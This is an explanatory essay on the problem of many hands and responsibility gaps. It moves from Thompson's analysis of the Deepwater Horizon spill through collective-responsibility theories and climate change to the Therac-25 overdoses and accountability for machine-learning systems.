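# The Problem of Many Hands and Responsibility Gaps in AI

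## Thompson's problem of many hands and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. It arises wherever a decision passes through several people before it takes effect, as in government departments, companies, hospitals and research projects. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and writers on engineering, medicine, finance and computing have since adopted the concept. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues later defined it more narrowly, as a gap between a group's responsibility and that of its members.

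In the 1970s, philosophers writing about politics focused on "dirty hands", the worry that public office may require people to do things that would be wrong in private life. Thompson complained in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004, a reprint of the original essay) that the official in their examples gathered the information and carried out the decision alone. Real policymaking is messier. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens describes people who join a committee, pick up its habits, add a rule or two of their own and leave before anyone can see whether the rules work.

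Much of the argument depends on distinguishing responsibility, accountability and liability, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) holds that people are responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it, and accountable if they have to answer for it or face sanctions. Bovens adds that accountability needs a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, that can ask questions and pass judgement. Liability is the duty to pay for a harm, and it can fall on someone who did nothing to deserve moral criticism. Thompson notes that the law ties degrees of fault to shares of compensation but moral judgement need not, so ranking officials by fault does not settle how much each should pay. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the US government made BP manage the clean-up and compensate victims while investigators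 and courts were still arguing over which companies and individuals were at fault.

### Two answers that Thompson rejected

One common answer is hierarchical responsibility, under which the person at the top answers for everyone below. British ministers work under such a rule. The minister answers to parliament, while civil servants stay out of public view and answer to their own superiors. Parliament therefore knows whom to summon. But the person at the top may have been unable to prevent the failure, which would make punishment unfair, and in politics leaders often go unpunished. Thompson repeats a passage from his 1980 article on the ritual of announcing "I accept full responsibility". The announcement makes a leader look brave and in control, and it often ends public debate before anyone has found out what the other officials did.

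The collective answer holds either every member or the organisation itself responsible. Philosophers have found this answer more attractive, and it has practical merits, since an organisation can pay compensation and reform itself in ways that a single employee cannot. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts fining organisations, and thinks the long philosophical dispute over whether they are moral agents matters little here, because a fine deters and compensates either way. But he objects to holding *only* organisations responsible, because that blames all the members equally or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. Even then, individuals bear many of the consequences, and individual officials have to carry out the reforms.

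Bovens and Thompson agree that collective accountability is too crude for most large organisations. Bovens gives the example of a fraud at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The director who ordered secret accounts, the head of finance who condoned them and a statistician who only processed data all belonged to the same organisation, but hardly anyone would blame them equally. Bovens does allow collective accountability for small bodies that decide together, such as a cabinet.

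### Cause, ignorance and compulsion

Thompson instead judges each person individually, using two conditions. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. An official either meets the causal condition or does not. The second condition, which Thompson calls volitional, concerns whether the person could have done otherwise, and it can be met to different degrees.

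In its ordinary form, the causal condition is a "but for" test, which a person meets if the outcome would not have happened but for what they did or failed to do. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, J. Patrick Dobel's (1988) review of Thompson's 1987 book, quotes Thompson's description of this criterion as "deliberately weak". A great many people meet it, and meeting it proves little because each person is only one causal factor among others. Identifying someone as *the* cause, or as a major one, requires a further judgement about what we expect of a person in that position. An oil executive may have done less than the rig's crew to bring about a blowout and still count as one of its most important causes, if the executive's failure was a dereliction of duty.

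Officials who want to deny that they helped cause an outcome often plead that the matter was not their job. Thompson mostly accepts this, since nobody can be culpable for every policy they might have influenced. He is more critical of George Ball, an American official whose formal duties covered Western Europe. Ball opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War, failed to stop it, and later explained his decision not to resign by saying that Vietnam was not his job. But President Johnson had made him a special adviser on exactly that question. Officials also remain responsible for what they did in earlier jobs. New York's mayor Abe Beame was not to blame for the measures he had to take in the city's fiscal crisis, but he had earlier been its controller and budget director, and carried a good share of the blame for the accounting practices that led to it. Dobel approved of Thompson's view of responsibility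 but worried that a strong sense of personal mission can also lead officials to go well beyond their jobs, as those who ran the Iran-Contra affair did when they deceived Congress.

Thompson's excuse from alternative cause is more troublesome: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Although often false in private life, this claim is often true in an organisation because one employee can stand in for another, and the excuse then succeeds under a strict "but for" test of causation.

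Suppose that a drilling permit needs a signature from only one of three officials, and that Adams, Baker and Cole all sign it. Adams could claim not to have caused the permit to take effect, because the other two signatures would have been enough. Baker and Cole could say the same. Anyone who accepts this excuse for one official has to accept it for all three, and so conclude that none of them caused the permit to take effect, even though they all signed it.

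Thompson's repair comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. If we set aside Baker's and Cole's signatures, the permit needs Adams's, so Adams is a cause. The same reasoning shows that Baker and Cole are causes too. The repair also handles a variant in which Adams alone signs while the other two stand ready to sign if Adams refuses. Adams can truthfully say that the permit would have gone through anyway, but Adams's signature was necessary once we set aside what Baker and Cole would have done. Baker and Cole were willing to sign but did not, so they did not cause the permit by signing.

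The repair suits cases where one act is enough by itself. If the permit needs two signatures and gets three, no single signature is sufficient or necessary, and Thompson's wording doesn't make clear which of the others to set aside.

Being a cause does not by itself make Adams responsible, since Adams may have an excuse of the second kind. Ignorance is such an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Officials who arrange not to be told things so that they can later deny knowing them are not excused, and neither are those who should have found out. Thompson would set the standard of care partly by how much is at stake.

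Officials are rarely literally compelled to act. An official who says "I had no choice" usually means that the choices were all bad, like those of Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, but the narrow range of options changes what we can blame or praise the captain for, so the inquiry has to establish which alternatives were realistically open. In Thompson's example, government regulators may have had to accept the added risks of drilling in deep water, but they had the authority to make the companies spend more on safety to match.

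### Who was responsible for the spill

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The Macondo well beneath it then released nearly five million barrels of oil. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* lists three companies involved in the drilling: BP, which leased the rig; Transocean, which owned it; and Halliburton, which was contracted to cement the well.

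A seven-member commission appointed by President Obama traced the blowout to "a series of identifiable mistakes" by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. In Thompson's summary, engineers got approval for pipes and casings that were riskier than their company's standards specified. Halliburton's cementing procedure had known flaws. Supervisors ignored early warnings that the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency, might fail. Transocean skipped a certification that might have caught the device's flaws. The spill response plan included measures to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. When the rig exploded, the workers did not know who was in charge.

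No single person can be named as the cause of the spill's environmental harm, because the harm depended on the well's design, the cement, the failed equipment and the slow response together. Thompson advises describing the outcome more narrowly. For example, asking who failed to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well reduces the candidates to a few people.

Before leaving a well, a crew can run a negative pressure test: they lower the pressure inside the well and watch whether oil or gas pushes in, which would mean that the cement is not holding. According to the National Academies, the Deepwater Horizon accident began with the decision to go ahead even though several such tests had indicated that the cement had failed as a barrier. A knowledgeable BP engineer was visiting the rig at the time, but BP's workers did not ask him about the odd results, according to the commission's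 expanded findings (Claims Journal, 2011). The commission thought that if anyone had consulted him or an engineer on shore, "the blowout might never have happened".

That "might" falls short of the "but for" test if the outcome in question is the blowout, let alone the spill of five million barrels of oil. But if the outcome is that the crew accepted a bad test result without asking someone qualified to read it, the failure to ask was plainly a cause. Ignorance is also a poor excuse here, since someone on board could have explained the result. It still excuses the crew in part, because no federal regulation specified how to run the test or what counted as passing, as ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation* reported. Part of the fault therefore lay with whoever should have written one.

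Executives far from the rig can be responsible under Thompson's account even if they did not know what the crew was doing that day, as long as they should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable. A competent manager expects someone to cut corners on safety when a company rewards people for finishing fast. The commission found that many of the decisions that raised the risk also saved the companies significant time and money, whether or not anyone meant to trade safety for savings.

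By this test, more people are responsible than the phrase "many hands" suggests, but they are responsible for smaller events within the disaster rather than for the disaster as a whole. Thompson concedes that after blame is apportioned to everyone as far as possible, "the enormity of the outcome exceeds even the collective sum" of what the individuals did. He also expected that the courts' awards, added together, would not match the damage.

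It is less clear that the remainder is missing blame. A small lapse can lead to vast harm and still be a small lapse, and Thompson himself denies that fault and compensation must match. On that view, some of the remainder is compensation that somebody has to pay. BP, which paid out tens of billions of dollars according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, could pay much of it without anyone first deciding who was blameworthy. Thompson takes the remainder more seriously, because if no one is responsible for the whole, or everyone is, then no one is likely to do anything about it.

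### Responsibility for the structure

Thompson's remedy is to shift the question from the disaster to the organisation in which it happened. Officials who knew of a dangerous defect in its structure and had the power to fix it are responsible for leaving it in place, even when the resulting harm is very large. But searching for these officials after a disaster soon runs into the problem of many hands again. Some of the designers have left, some knew of the defect but lacked the power to fix it, and others had the power but did not know. Thompson therefore wants to assign what he calls "design responsibility" in advance. An inquiry first separates the errors of individuals from the defects of the structure. Then the organisation or the government names particular people as overseers, who must monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone will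 know whom to blame, however many people contribute to the next disaster. Adding the duty to existing job descriptions would not be enough, so the remedy requires new offices and, as Thompson admits, involves more people.

The first step is easy to skip, as the inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 shows. "Our aim has not been to assign individual blame," wrote the bipartisan commission that Congress created, and one of its two chairs later explained that listing bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson understands the political calculation but thinks it did real damage. The report attributed the attacks to things like a "failure of imagination" and described management failures in sentences such as "Information was not shared", without identifying who had failed to share it, so a reader who wanted to redesign the agencies could not tell which offices to change.

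Thompson's example is the complaint by Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, that the national security adviser Condoleezza Rice and others had not taken the threat seriously. Clarke also had less direct access to the president under Bush than under Clinton. Rice may have neglected her duty, or the reorganised White House may have kept the warnings from getting through, and each diagnosis calls for a different reform. In a note, Thompson corrects the criticism that the commission named no one, since its report pointedly criticised George Tenet, the director of the CIA, for not reorganising his agency. Thompson does not share the wish of the victims' families to see officials shamed or dismissed. He thinks an inquiry need not publish names as long as it finds out who decided what and which alternatives they had.

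The oil spill commission did not assign specific blame either. Thompson rates it higher because its members were mostly independent experts, and because an investigator could trace many of the mistakes it listed to particular people or small groups.

Overseers must be independent and knowledgeable, so that neither of the two excuses, compulsion and ignorance, applies to them. These requirements conflict, because useful knowledge of an organisation comes from years inside it and from friends who still work there, and an overseer who relies on those friends is not fully independent.

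For years, the Minerals Management Service, the main federal regulator of drilling in the Gulf, had to both promote drilling and police it. Its senior officials received perks from the industry and could expect jobs there later. After the spill, the government split the agency into three, which separated the conflicting tasks. But the people who understand deep-water drilling well enough to regulate it still come from the same backgrounds as the people who do it, and tend to see things their way.

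For that reason Thompson favours adding a body with a different outlook, a citizens' advisory council like the one Alaska got after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989. An earlier federal panel had outlined such councils, with 10 to 20 members drawn from affected parties and ordinary residents, and with government officials attending but not voting. The council would sit beside the regulator rather than above it, because a higher overseer would itself need an overseer, and so on without end.

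Where a higher body is unavoidable, Thompson would give it a different and smaller task than the body below it. His model is a proposal made after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had been choosing and paying the agencies that rated their securities, so an agency that gave honest low ratings risked losing the client. Under the proposal, an independent board would choose the agency for each new issue of securities, based on the agencies' past performance, but would not interfere with the rating. The Senate adopted the measure, but it was left out of the final law. A bill to require citizens' councils in other oil regions also failed in Congress.

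## When a group is responsible and no member is: climate change and a committee vote

Thompson's problem is the difficulty of identifying who is responsible, and his method can usually be used to identify someone. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues, in a 2012 article on climate change and a 2015 book, use the same name for a situation in which no individual is responsible. The book's definition, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says that the problem of many hands occurs when we can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members responsible.

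The two problems can occur separately. Suppose a company's records burn and no one can find out which of two engineers approved a faulty valve. Thompson's difficulty is severe, but one of the engineers is still responsible, so there is no gap in van de Poel's sense. There may also be a gap even when everyone knows exactly what each person did.

### Five senses of responsibility

Whether there is a gap also depends on the kind of responsibility in question. The 2015 book distinguishes five. Two are forward-looking. Responsibility as obligation is the duty to see to it that something happens, and responsibility as virtue is the disposition to take on such duties willingly and to use judgement when they conflict. The other three, accountability, blameworthiness and liability, concern something that has already happened.

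These senses require different amounts of control, as van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, show with the case of someone who slaps another person during a seizure. The victim can fairly demand an explanation, because she has good reason to suspect that the slap was deliberate. Once she hears about the seizure, blame is out of place. But if she is badly hurt, the person who slapped her arguably still has to call a doctor, since that takes control only over what happens next. A gap in blameworthiness therefore need not be a gap in liability. (Some philosophers disagree, and tie moral liability to blame.)

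On an account that van de Poel and Sand take from the philosopher Robert Goodin, someone with a forward-looking responsibility has to make sure that a process is in place to bring about the result, check on it from time to time, and step in if it stops working. Someone who does all this has met the responsibility and doesn't deserve blame if the result still doesn't come about. *The Food Warden*, a study of responsibility in synthetic biology, notes that blame requires wrongdoing, which may consist in neglecting a forward-looking responsibility. So if checking the valve was nobody's job, there may be nobody to blame when it fails. Thompson's proposal to name overseers in advance is aimed at this problem.

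### Climate change, condition by condition

Piazza (2021), in *Collective Responsibility in the Cooperative Governance of Climate Change*, follows van de Poel in setting three conditions for a forward-looking responsibility to prevent an outcome. The agent must be capable of moral agency, it must have a real causal effect on the outcome, and bringing about the outcome must be wrong.

An ordinary adult is capable of moral agency but seems to fail the causal condition. Piazza compares emitters to herders who share a pasture. Each herder gets the full price of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone keeps adding animals. The philosopher Baylor Johnson argues that one user's restraint has no reasonable chance of saving such a resource, because it mostly benefits less scrupulous users and everyone knows this. As for wrongdoing, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong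 argues that a person who fails to cut their emissions does nothing wrong, because those emissions are neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming and the person intends no harm.

Humanity as a whole appears to meet all three conditions. It could prevent the worst of climate change, it does wrong by causing it, and it can act as a moral agent as long as its members coordinate to some extent. So humanity has a responsibility that no individual has.

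The argument about individuals is weaker than it looks. Sinnott-Armstrong's point about necessity is Thompson's excuse from alternative cause on a global scale, and van de Poel and Sand discuss a case that counts against it. Three people, unaware of each other, each pour a chemical into a lake, and any two of the doses are enough to poison it. None of the three made a difference, yet most of us would hold all three equally responsible. Van de Poel and Sand therefore consider a weaker test, which a person passes if their act would have made a difference in at least one scenario. Each of the three passes, because their dose would have mattered if one of the others had not poured. So does each person who signed the drilling permit, which needed two signatures and got three. Van de Poel and Sand concede that the test may be too weak.

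On this test, ordinary emitters may share responsibility for warming that has already happened. But this doesn't give any of them the power to prevent future warming, so the forward-looking gap remains. Some individuals, however, have considerable power. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* describes a hypothetical head of an energy company whose choice of strategy releases billions of tons of avoidable carbon dioxide. She could hardly claim that her choice made no difference, though she might plead ignorance.

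The argument about humanity has its own problem. According to *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, a random collection of people has no responsibility beyond that of its members, because they are not related in a way that makes them a further agent. If humanity is such a collection, no group is responsible and there is no gap to explain. The 2015 book covers this case with its category of "occasional collection", meaning people who share no aim but whom we can reasonably expect to form a group to prevent a harm. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, also counts emitters as a responsible group despite their lack of structure, though only "weakly" so.

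But expecting people to form a group means expecting something of each of them. Van de Poel and Sand accept this, and think individuals have responsibilities concerning climate change, such as helping to bring about collective agreements. They also think it would be odd to hold each person responsible for all of it. This leaves a narrower gap than if individuals had no responsibility at all.

### Objections to the book

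The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks the book leaves it unclear what a group is. To avoid group minds, the book defines a collective aim as something in the minds of individuals whose content "may be irreducibly collective". That phrase might mean only that nobody can achieve the aim alone, or something much stronger.

The review also objects to the book's treatment of consequentialism, the view that we should do whatever has the best results. The book suggests that a consequentialist could assign a responsibility to whoever is in the best position to carry it out. But that person may be able to do more good by doing something else. For example, the engineer best placed to inspect a valve may also be the only person who can put out a fire.

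The most important objection is to the book's proposed remedy, which is to have the people involved help design the procedure for distributing responsibilities. The book draws on John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral outlooks support the same arrangements for different reasons. The reviewer asks why people who disagree about what makes a distribution fair should agree on a fair distribution, and warns that the overlap "may, in fact, be empty". This is a serious problem for climate change, where rival ideas of fairness would require countries to pay very different amounts. I expect it to matter less in a laboratory or on a hospital ward, where colleagues often settle who checks what without agreeing on a moral theory.

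### A permit that every member opposed

Climate change is a poor test of whether such gaps can exist, because it is unclear whether any group is responsible. The philosopher Philip Pettit described a clearer case, in which a committee reaches a decision that all its members reject. Suppose that Adams, Baker and Cole, the officials from the drilling example, now sit on a committee that must issue a permit if the well's design is safe, the crew is qualified and the spill plan is adequate. They vote on each question separately.

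| | Is the design safe? | Is the crew qualified? | Is the spill plan adequate? | Should the permit be issued? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Baker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cole | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes |

Each member thinks that one requirement is unmet and so opposes the permit. But a majority finds each requirement met, so the committee issues the permit. Pettit thinks that if the well then blows out, no member can fairly take the blame for a decision they all opposed.

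Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, disagree. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person can act intentionally, contributed causally to the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. An act contributes causally if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Adams's vote for the design easily meets this test, since without it the committee would have rejected the design and refused the permit. Adams also had an alternative, voting against the design despite believing it safe. The same goes for Baker and Cole. The members escape responsibility only if voting against their beliefs would have been wrong, and Braham and van Hees think it can be permissible.

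How convincing this is depends on the committee's job. Legislators often vote tactically, but an engineer who calls a safe design unsafe is falsifying a safety record. Even then, an honest member could have pointed out that all three opposed the permit and asked for a vote on the permit itself. If the rules forbade that, whoever wrote them bears some responsibility for the outcome.

### Voids and fragmentation

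Braham and van Hees call an outcome for which no individual is responsible a responsibility void. They reject Pettit's example but accept that voids exist. In one example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither could have made a meeting more likely by choosing differently, so neither is responsible for the failure. The missed meeting is harmless, but Braham and van Hees cite a case of share-cropping in India in which a similar failure of coordination helps to keep people poor.

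Responsibility can also fragment, with different people responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee chooses between Ben and Alice, who both study social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is tied three ways until the chair votes for Ben. The member who voted for Alice helped create the tie, and could have made the hiring of a social choice theorist less likely by voting for Charlie. That member is therefore responsible for the choice of field but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the choice of field. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

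Their theorem says that any decision procedure that never produces a void or fragments responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one person can force any outcome regardless of what the others do. For any other procedure, the theorem guarantees only that some combination of choices and beliefs will produce a void or fragmentation, not that every vote will. It also counts almost any feature of an outcome as something to be responsible for, including trivial ones such as the new colleague's baldness, although the proof does not need all of them.

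Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation, since dictatorship is worse and voids let culpable people escape blame. The oil spill looks much like fragmentation, with different people responsible for the cement, the test and the spill plan. But fragmentation requires somebody to judge which features matter most, and anyone who wants to avoid blame can contest that judgement. It can also make people responsible for outcomes that conflict with their values. In the 2000 US presidential election, Floridians who voted for Ralph Nader were, on this account, responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because they could have made it less likely by voting for Al Gore. Most of them were much closer to Gore's politics than to Bush's.

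### Responsibility for leaving a void

Even if nobody is responsible for an outcome, somebody may be responsible for the fact that nobody is. For example, when a conference fails to review a paper because nobody was assigned to it, the natural person to ask for an explanation is the chair who should have assigned a reviewer.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) formalizes this idea mathematically. It uses a stricter test than Braham and van Hees, under which people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Voids, which Jiang and Naumov call responsibility gaps, are common under this test. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of clemency for prisoners on death row, which in many US states requires the support of both a board and the governor.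 If the board refuses, the state executes the prisoner, and a DNA test later proves the prisoner innocent, then neither the board nor the governor is responsible under this test. The governor could not overrule the board, and the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival because the governor might have refused clemency.

But if the board had supported clemency, the governor would have had the final say and would have been responsible for any execution. So the board could have prevented the void, and this makes the board "second-order" responsible. If nobody could have prevented the void, there is a second-order void, and we can ask who is third-order responsible for that.

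An example with three factories on a river shows that responsibility can extend to a third order. Each factory has 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. The factories decide in turn whether to pollute, each knowing what the earlier ones did. If only the last factory pollutes, it is responsible in the ordinary sense. If the first holds back and the second pollutes, the second is second-order responsible, since by holding back it would have left the decision to the third. If the first pollutes, nobody is responsible in the ordinary or second-order sense, but the first is third-order responsible.

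Jiang and Naumov prove that if at most *d* agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing the earlier actions, no void remains at order *d*, so somebody is responsible at some level. The proof does not cover people who act simultaneously, and going up the levels would not make either of the two friends who missed each other responsible, since neither could have guaranteed that they would meet or that anyone would be responsible if they didn't.

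Sometimes fewer levels are enough, but it is hard to tell when. Checking the first level means asking whether, *for every* harmful combination of actions, *there is* an agent with an alternative that would have prevented the harm *for every* response by the others. This question has three alternating steps, and each further level adds two. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking level *d* is as hard as any problem with 2*d* + 1 such steps, so no method can do it efficiently in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For a small committee, one can list all the cases.

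The strict test creates some of the voids that the higher levels fill. The clemency board escapes ordinary responsibility only because the governor might have refused anyway, which is the excuse from alternative cause again. Under Braham and van Hees's test, the board is responsible for the execution because supporting clemency would have made its own contribution to the death less likely.

### A theorem about people and AI agents

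Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that gaps become unavoidable in some groups of people and AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task through many steps and use tools on their own. They lay down four premises about how to divide responsibility for an outcome:

- Only those who causally contributed get a share.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did.
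- At least one share is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to the whole.

The theorem applies when people and AI agents form a feedback loop, each influencing the next, and the AI agents are sufficiently autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga score autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often an agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The lowest score among the AI agents limits how well anyone in the loop can foresee the outcome. If that score is 0.7, nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 0.3. The shares of responsibility in a loop of three then add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth belongs to nobody. In general, the premises conflict once autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members in the smallest loop. They conflict even without the premise about trivial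 shares.

The arithmetic is simple, so the result depends almost entirely on the premises, and the one about foresight is hard to accept. Suppose a man camping alone leaves a fire burning, knowing it has a one in four chance of spreading, and it burns down the forest. The premise limits his share of the responsibility to a quarter. Nobody else contributed, so no one is responsible for the other three quarters, even though the case involves no AI and no feedback loop. Most people would say the low probability makes him less reckless, but that he is still the only person responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their threshold only by assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least one.

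The theorem also concerns outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects. This leaves out the company that built the agents and the manager who connected them, unless they are in the loop. If their decisions made the harm more likely, they can take a share of the responsibility too. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the contradiction disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. They tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and the threshold matched the formula. This checks only that the model is consistent, and they have not yet measured the autonomy of any deployed system.

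The premises also allow AI agents to hold shares of responsibility. In a loop of one person and two AI agents, a division of responsibility can satisfy all four premises while giving most of it to the agents. If only people can be responsible, the person would have to bear all of it, which the premise about foresight rules out when the agents have any autonomy.

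## From faulty software to learning machines: the Therac-25 and autonomous weapons

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account, pieced together from lawsuits and regulators' files. Because the machine did not learn, the case helps separate the effects of computers in general on responsibility from those AI might add.

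### How the overdoses happened

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a target, and a filter then greatly weakened the X-rays before they reached the patient. A turntable moved the target and filter in and out of the beam. If the machine fired the stronger beam while they were out of the way, the patient got an enormous dose.

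In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. Because of a programming error, the machine could miss a correction made during the eight seconds or so it took to set its magnets. It missed hers, and fired the strong current used for X-rays with the turntable set for electrons. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and reported a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again.

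The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was already getting up to find help. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. His prescribed dose was 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and simulations later suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same thing happened to another patient in Tyler, who also died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction, and found that it depended on how fast she typed. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them to type faster.

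### Who contributed

A single programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing code from two earlier machines. One, the Therac-20, had the same error, but it only blew fuses because separate circuits kept the beam from turning on. AECL left many such safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Neither the programmer's mistake nor AECL's decision would have hurt the Tyler patients without the other. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion without justifying the figure.

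AECL's response to complaints is harder to excuse. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could have failed to spread its electron beam, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. When the machine burned a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, seven weeks later, AECL suspected a faulty switch. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it modified the switch and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. In February 1986 AECL assured a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the machine could not have caused a patient's injury, and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton injury and received notice of a lawsuit over the one in Marietta.

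Others missed chances to intervene. Canada's radiation bureau asked AECL in November 1985 to make the machine shut down fully after a dose error. AECL merely reduced the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three, and the bureau had not yet compelled it to do more by the time of the Tyler accidents. US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. The hospital in Tyler treated a patient while both of its monitors were out of use. Its operator pressed "proceed", but her instructors had taught her that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

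Leveson and Turner warn against attributing such accidents to a single cause, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the case a classic example of many hands. Still, Thompson's advice to describe the outcome more narrowly works well here. A technical support supervisor at AECL wrote the letter to Yakima. Either he knew about Hamilton and misled the hospital, or he did not know and the fault lies with the managers who had no procedure for following up reports of injuries. So there was probably no gap in van de Poel's sense, at least for the later overdoses, but accountability failed. The programmer left AECL in 1986, and its employees could tell lawyers nothing about the programmer's training or experience. The lawsuit was settled before anyone took the programmer's testimony.

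### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum drew on the Therac-25 in a 1996 essay on why people rarely answer for the harm computers do. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she holds that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty conduct caused it, and she calls them accountable when they step forward to answer for it. She describes four barriers to accountability, which she and her co-authors restate in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

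The first barrier is the problem of many hands. Companies write software in teams, build it from modules that other people wrote, and connect it to other software and to hardware that may also be faulty. Even though the Therac-25 had only one programmer, AECL's quality assurance manager did not know that it contained code from the Therac-20.

Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. Leveson and Turner write that "there is always another software bug" and conclude that engineers should design systems so that no single software error is enough to cause a catastrophe. A company that expects bugs has more reason to keep the hardware safeguards, so the inevitability of bugs is a weaker excuse for whoever removed those safeguards than for the programmer.

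People also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The bullet helped cause the death, but it had no intentions. AECL, however, at first insisted that the Therac-25 could not be at fault. Blaming the whole affair on "software error" leaves out the safety analysis and the letter to Yakima, but it became tempting once the programming error came to light.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products but use licences to disclaim responsibility for what those products do. AECL refused to show hospitals its source code, so the hospitals had to take its word that the software was safe. The company did not escape liability entirely, since the patient from Marietta sued and obtained a settlement.

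Nissenbaum proposed three remedies. The first is to keep accountability separate from liability, so that paying a victim does not end the search for whoever was at fault. The second is for the profession to adopt a standard of care for work such as testing, documentation and independent review, so that people can tell a negligent error from an unavoidable one. The third is strict liability, which makes producers pay for harm from defective software even if no one proves negligence. She wanted it for consumer software and for software with a large effect on society. Strict liability would have given AECL a financial reason to investigate the first complaint, but it would not have made anyone explain the letter to Yakima, which is a good argument for keeping accountability separate from liability.

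### Machine learning and AI supply chains

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Cooper and colleagues think this raises all four barriers. One group chooses the data, another trains the model and a third monitors it in use. Many developers also start from a model that a large company has already trained, which is also the work of many hands. If the finished system discriminates against some users, the original company can say it never intended this use, and the developer can blame the model it received.

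Machine learning also changes what counts as a bug, because errors are a normal part of a statistical system. Suppose a program detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy and misses one patient's tumour. The developers can call the miss a bug or say that the program is performing as promised. Cooper and colleagues object that the error rate results from human decisions, including the decision that 94% was good enough. They are right that somebody should have to defend that decision. But it may be a good one, for example if doctors miss more tumours than the program does. In that case, nobody deserves blame, though the patient is owed an explanation and perhaps compensation.

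Companies can also shift blame to the user, as Cooper and colleagues say happened in accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, and can cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Cooper and colleagues recommend audits at every stage of development, and strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. They take some encouragement from research on discrimination by algorithms, which many computer scientists treated as a problem to solve rather than an unavoidable effect of biased data. Whether an error is considered inevitable therefore depends partly on what a profession is willing to tolerate.

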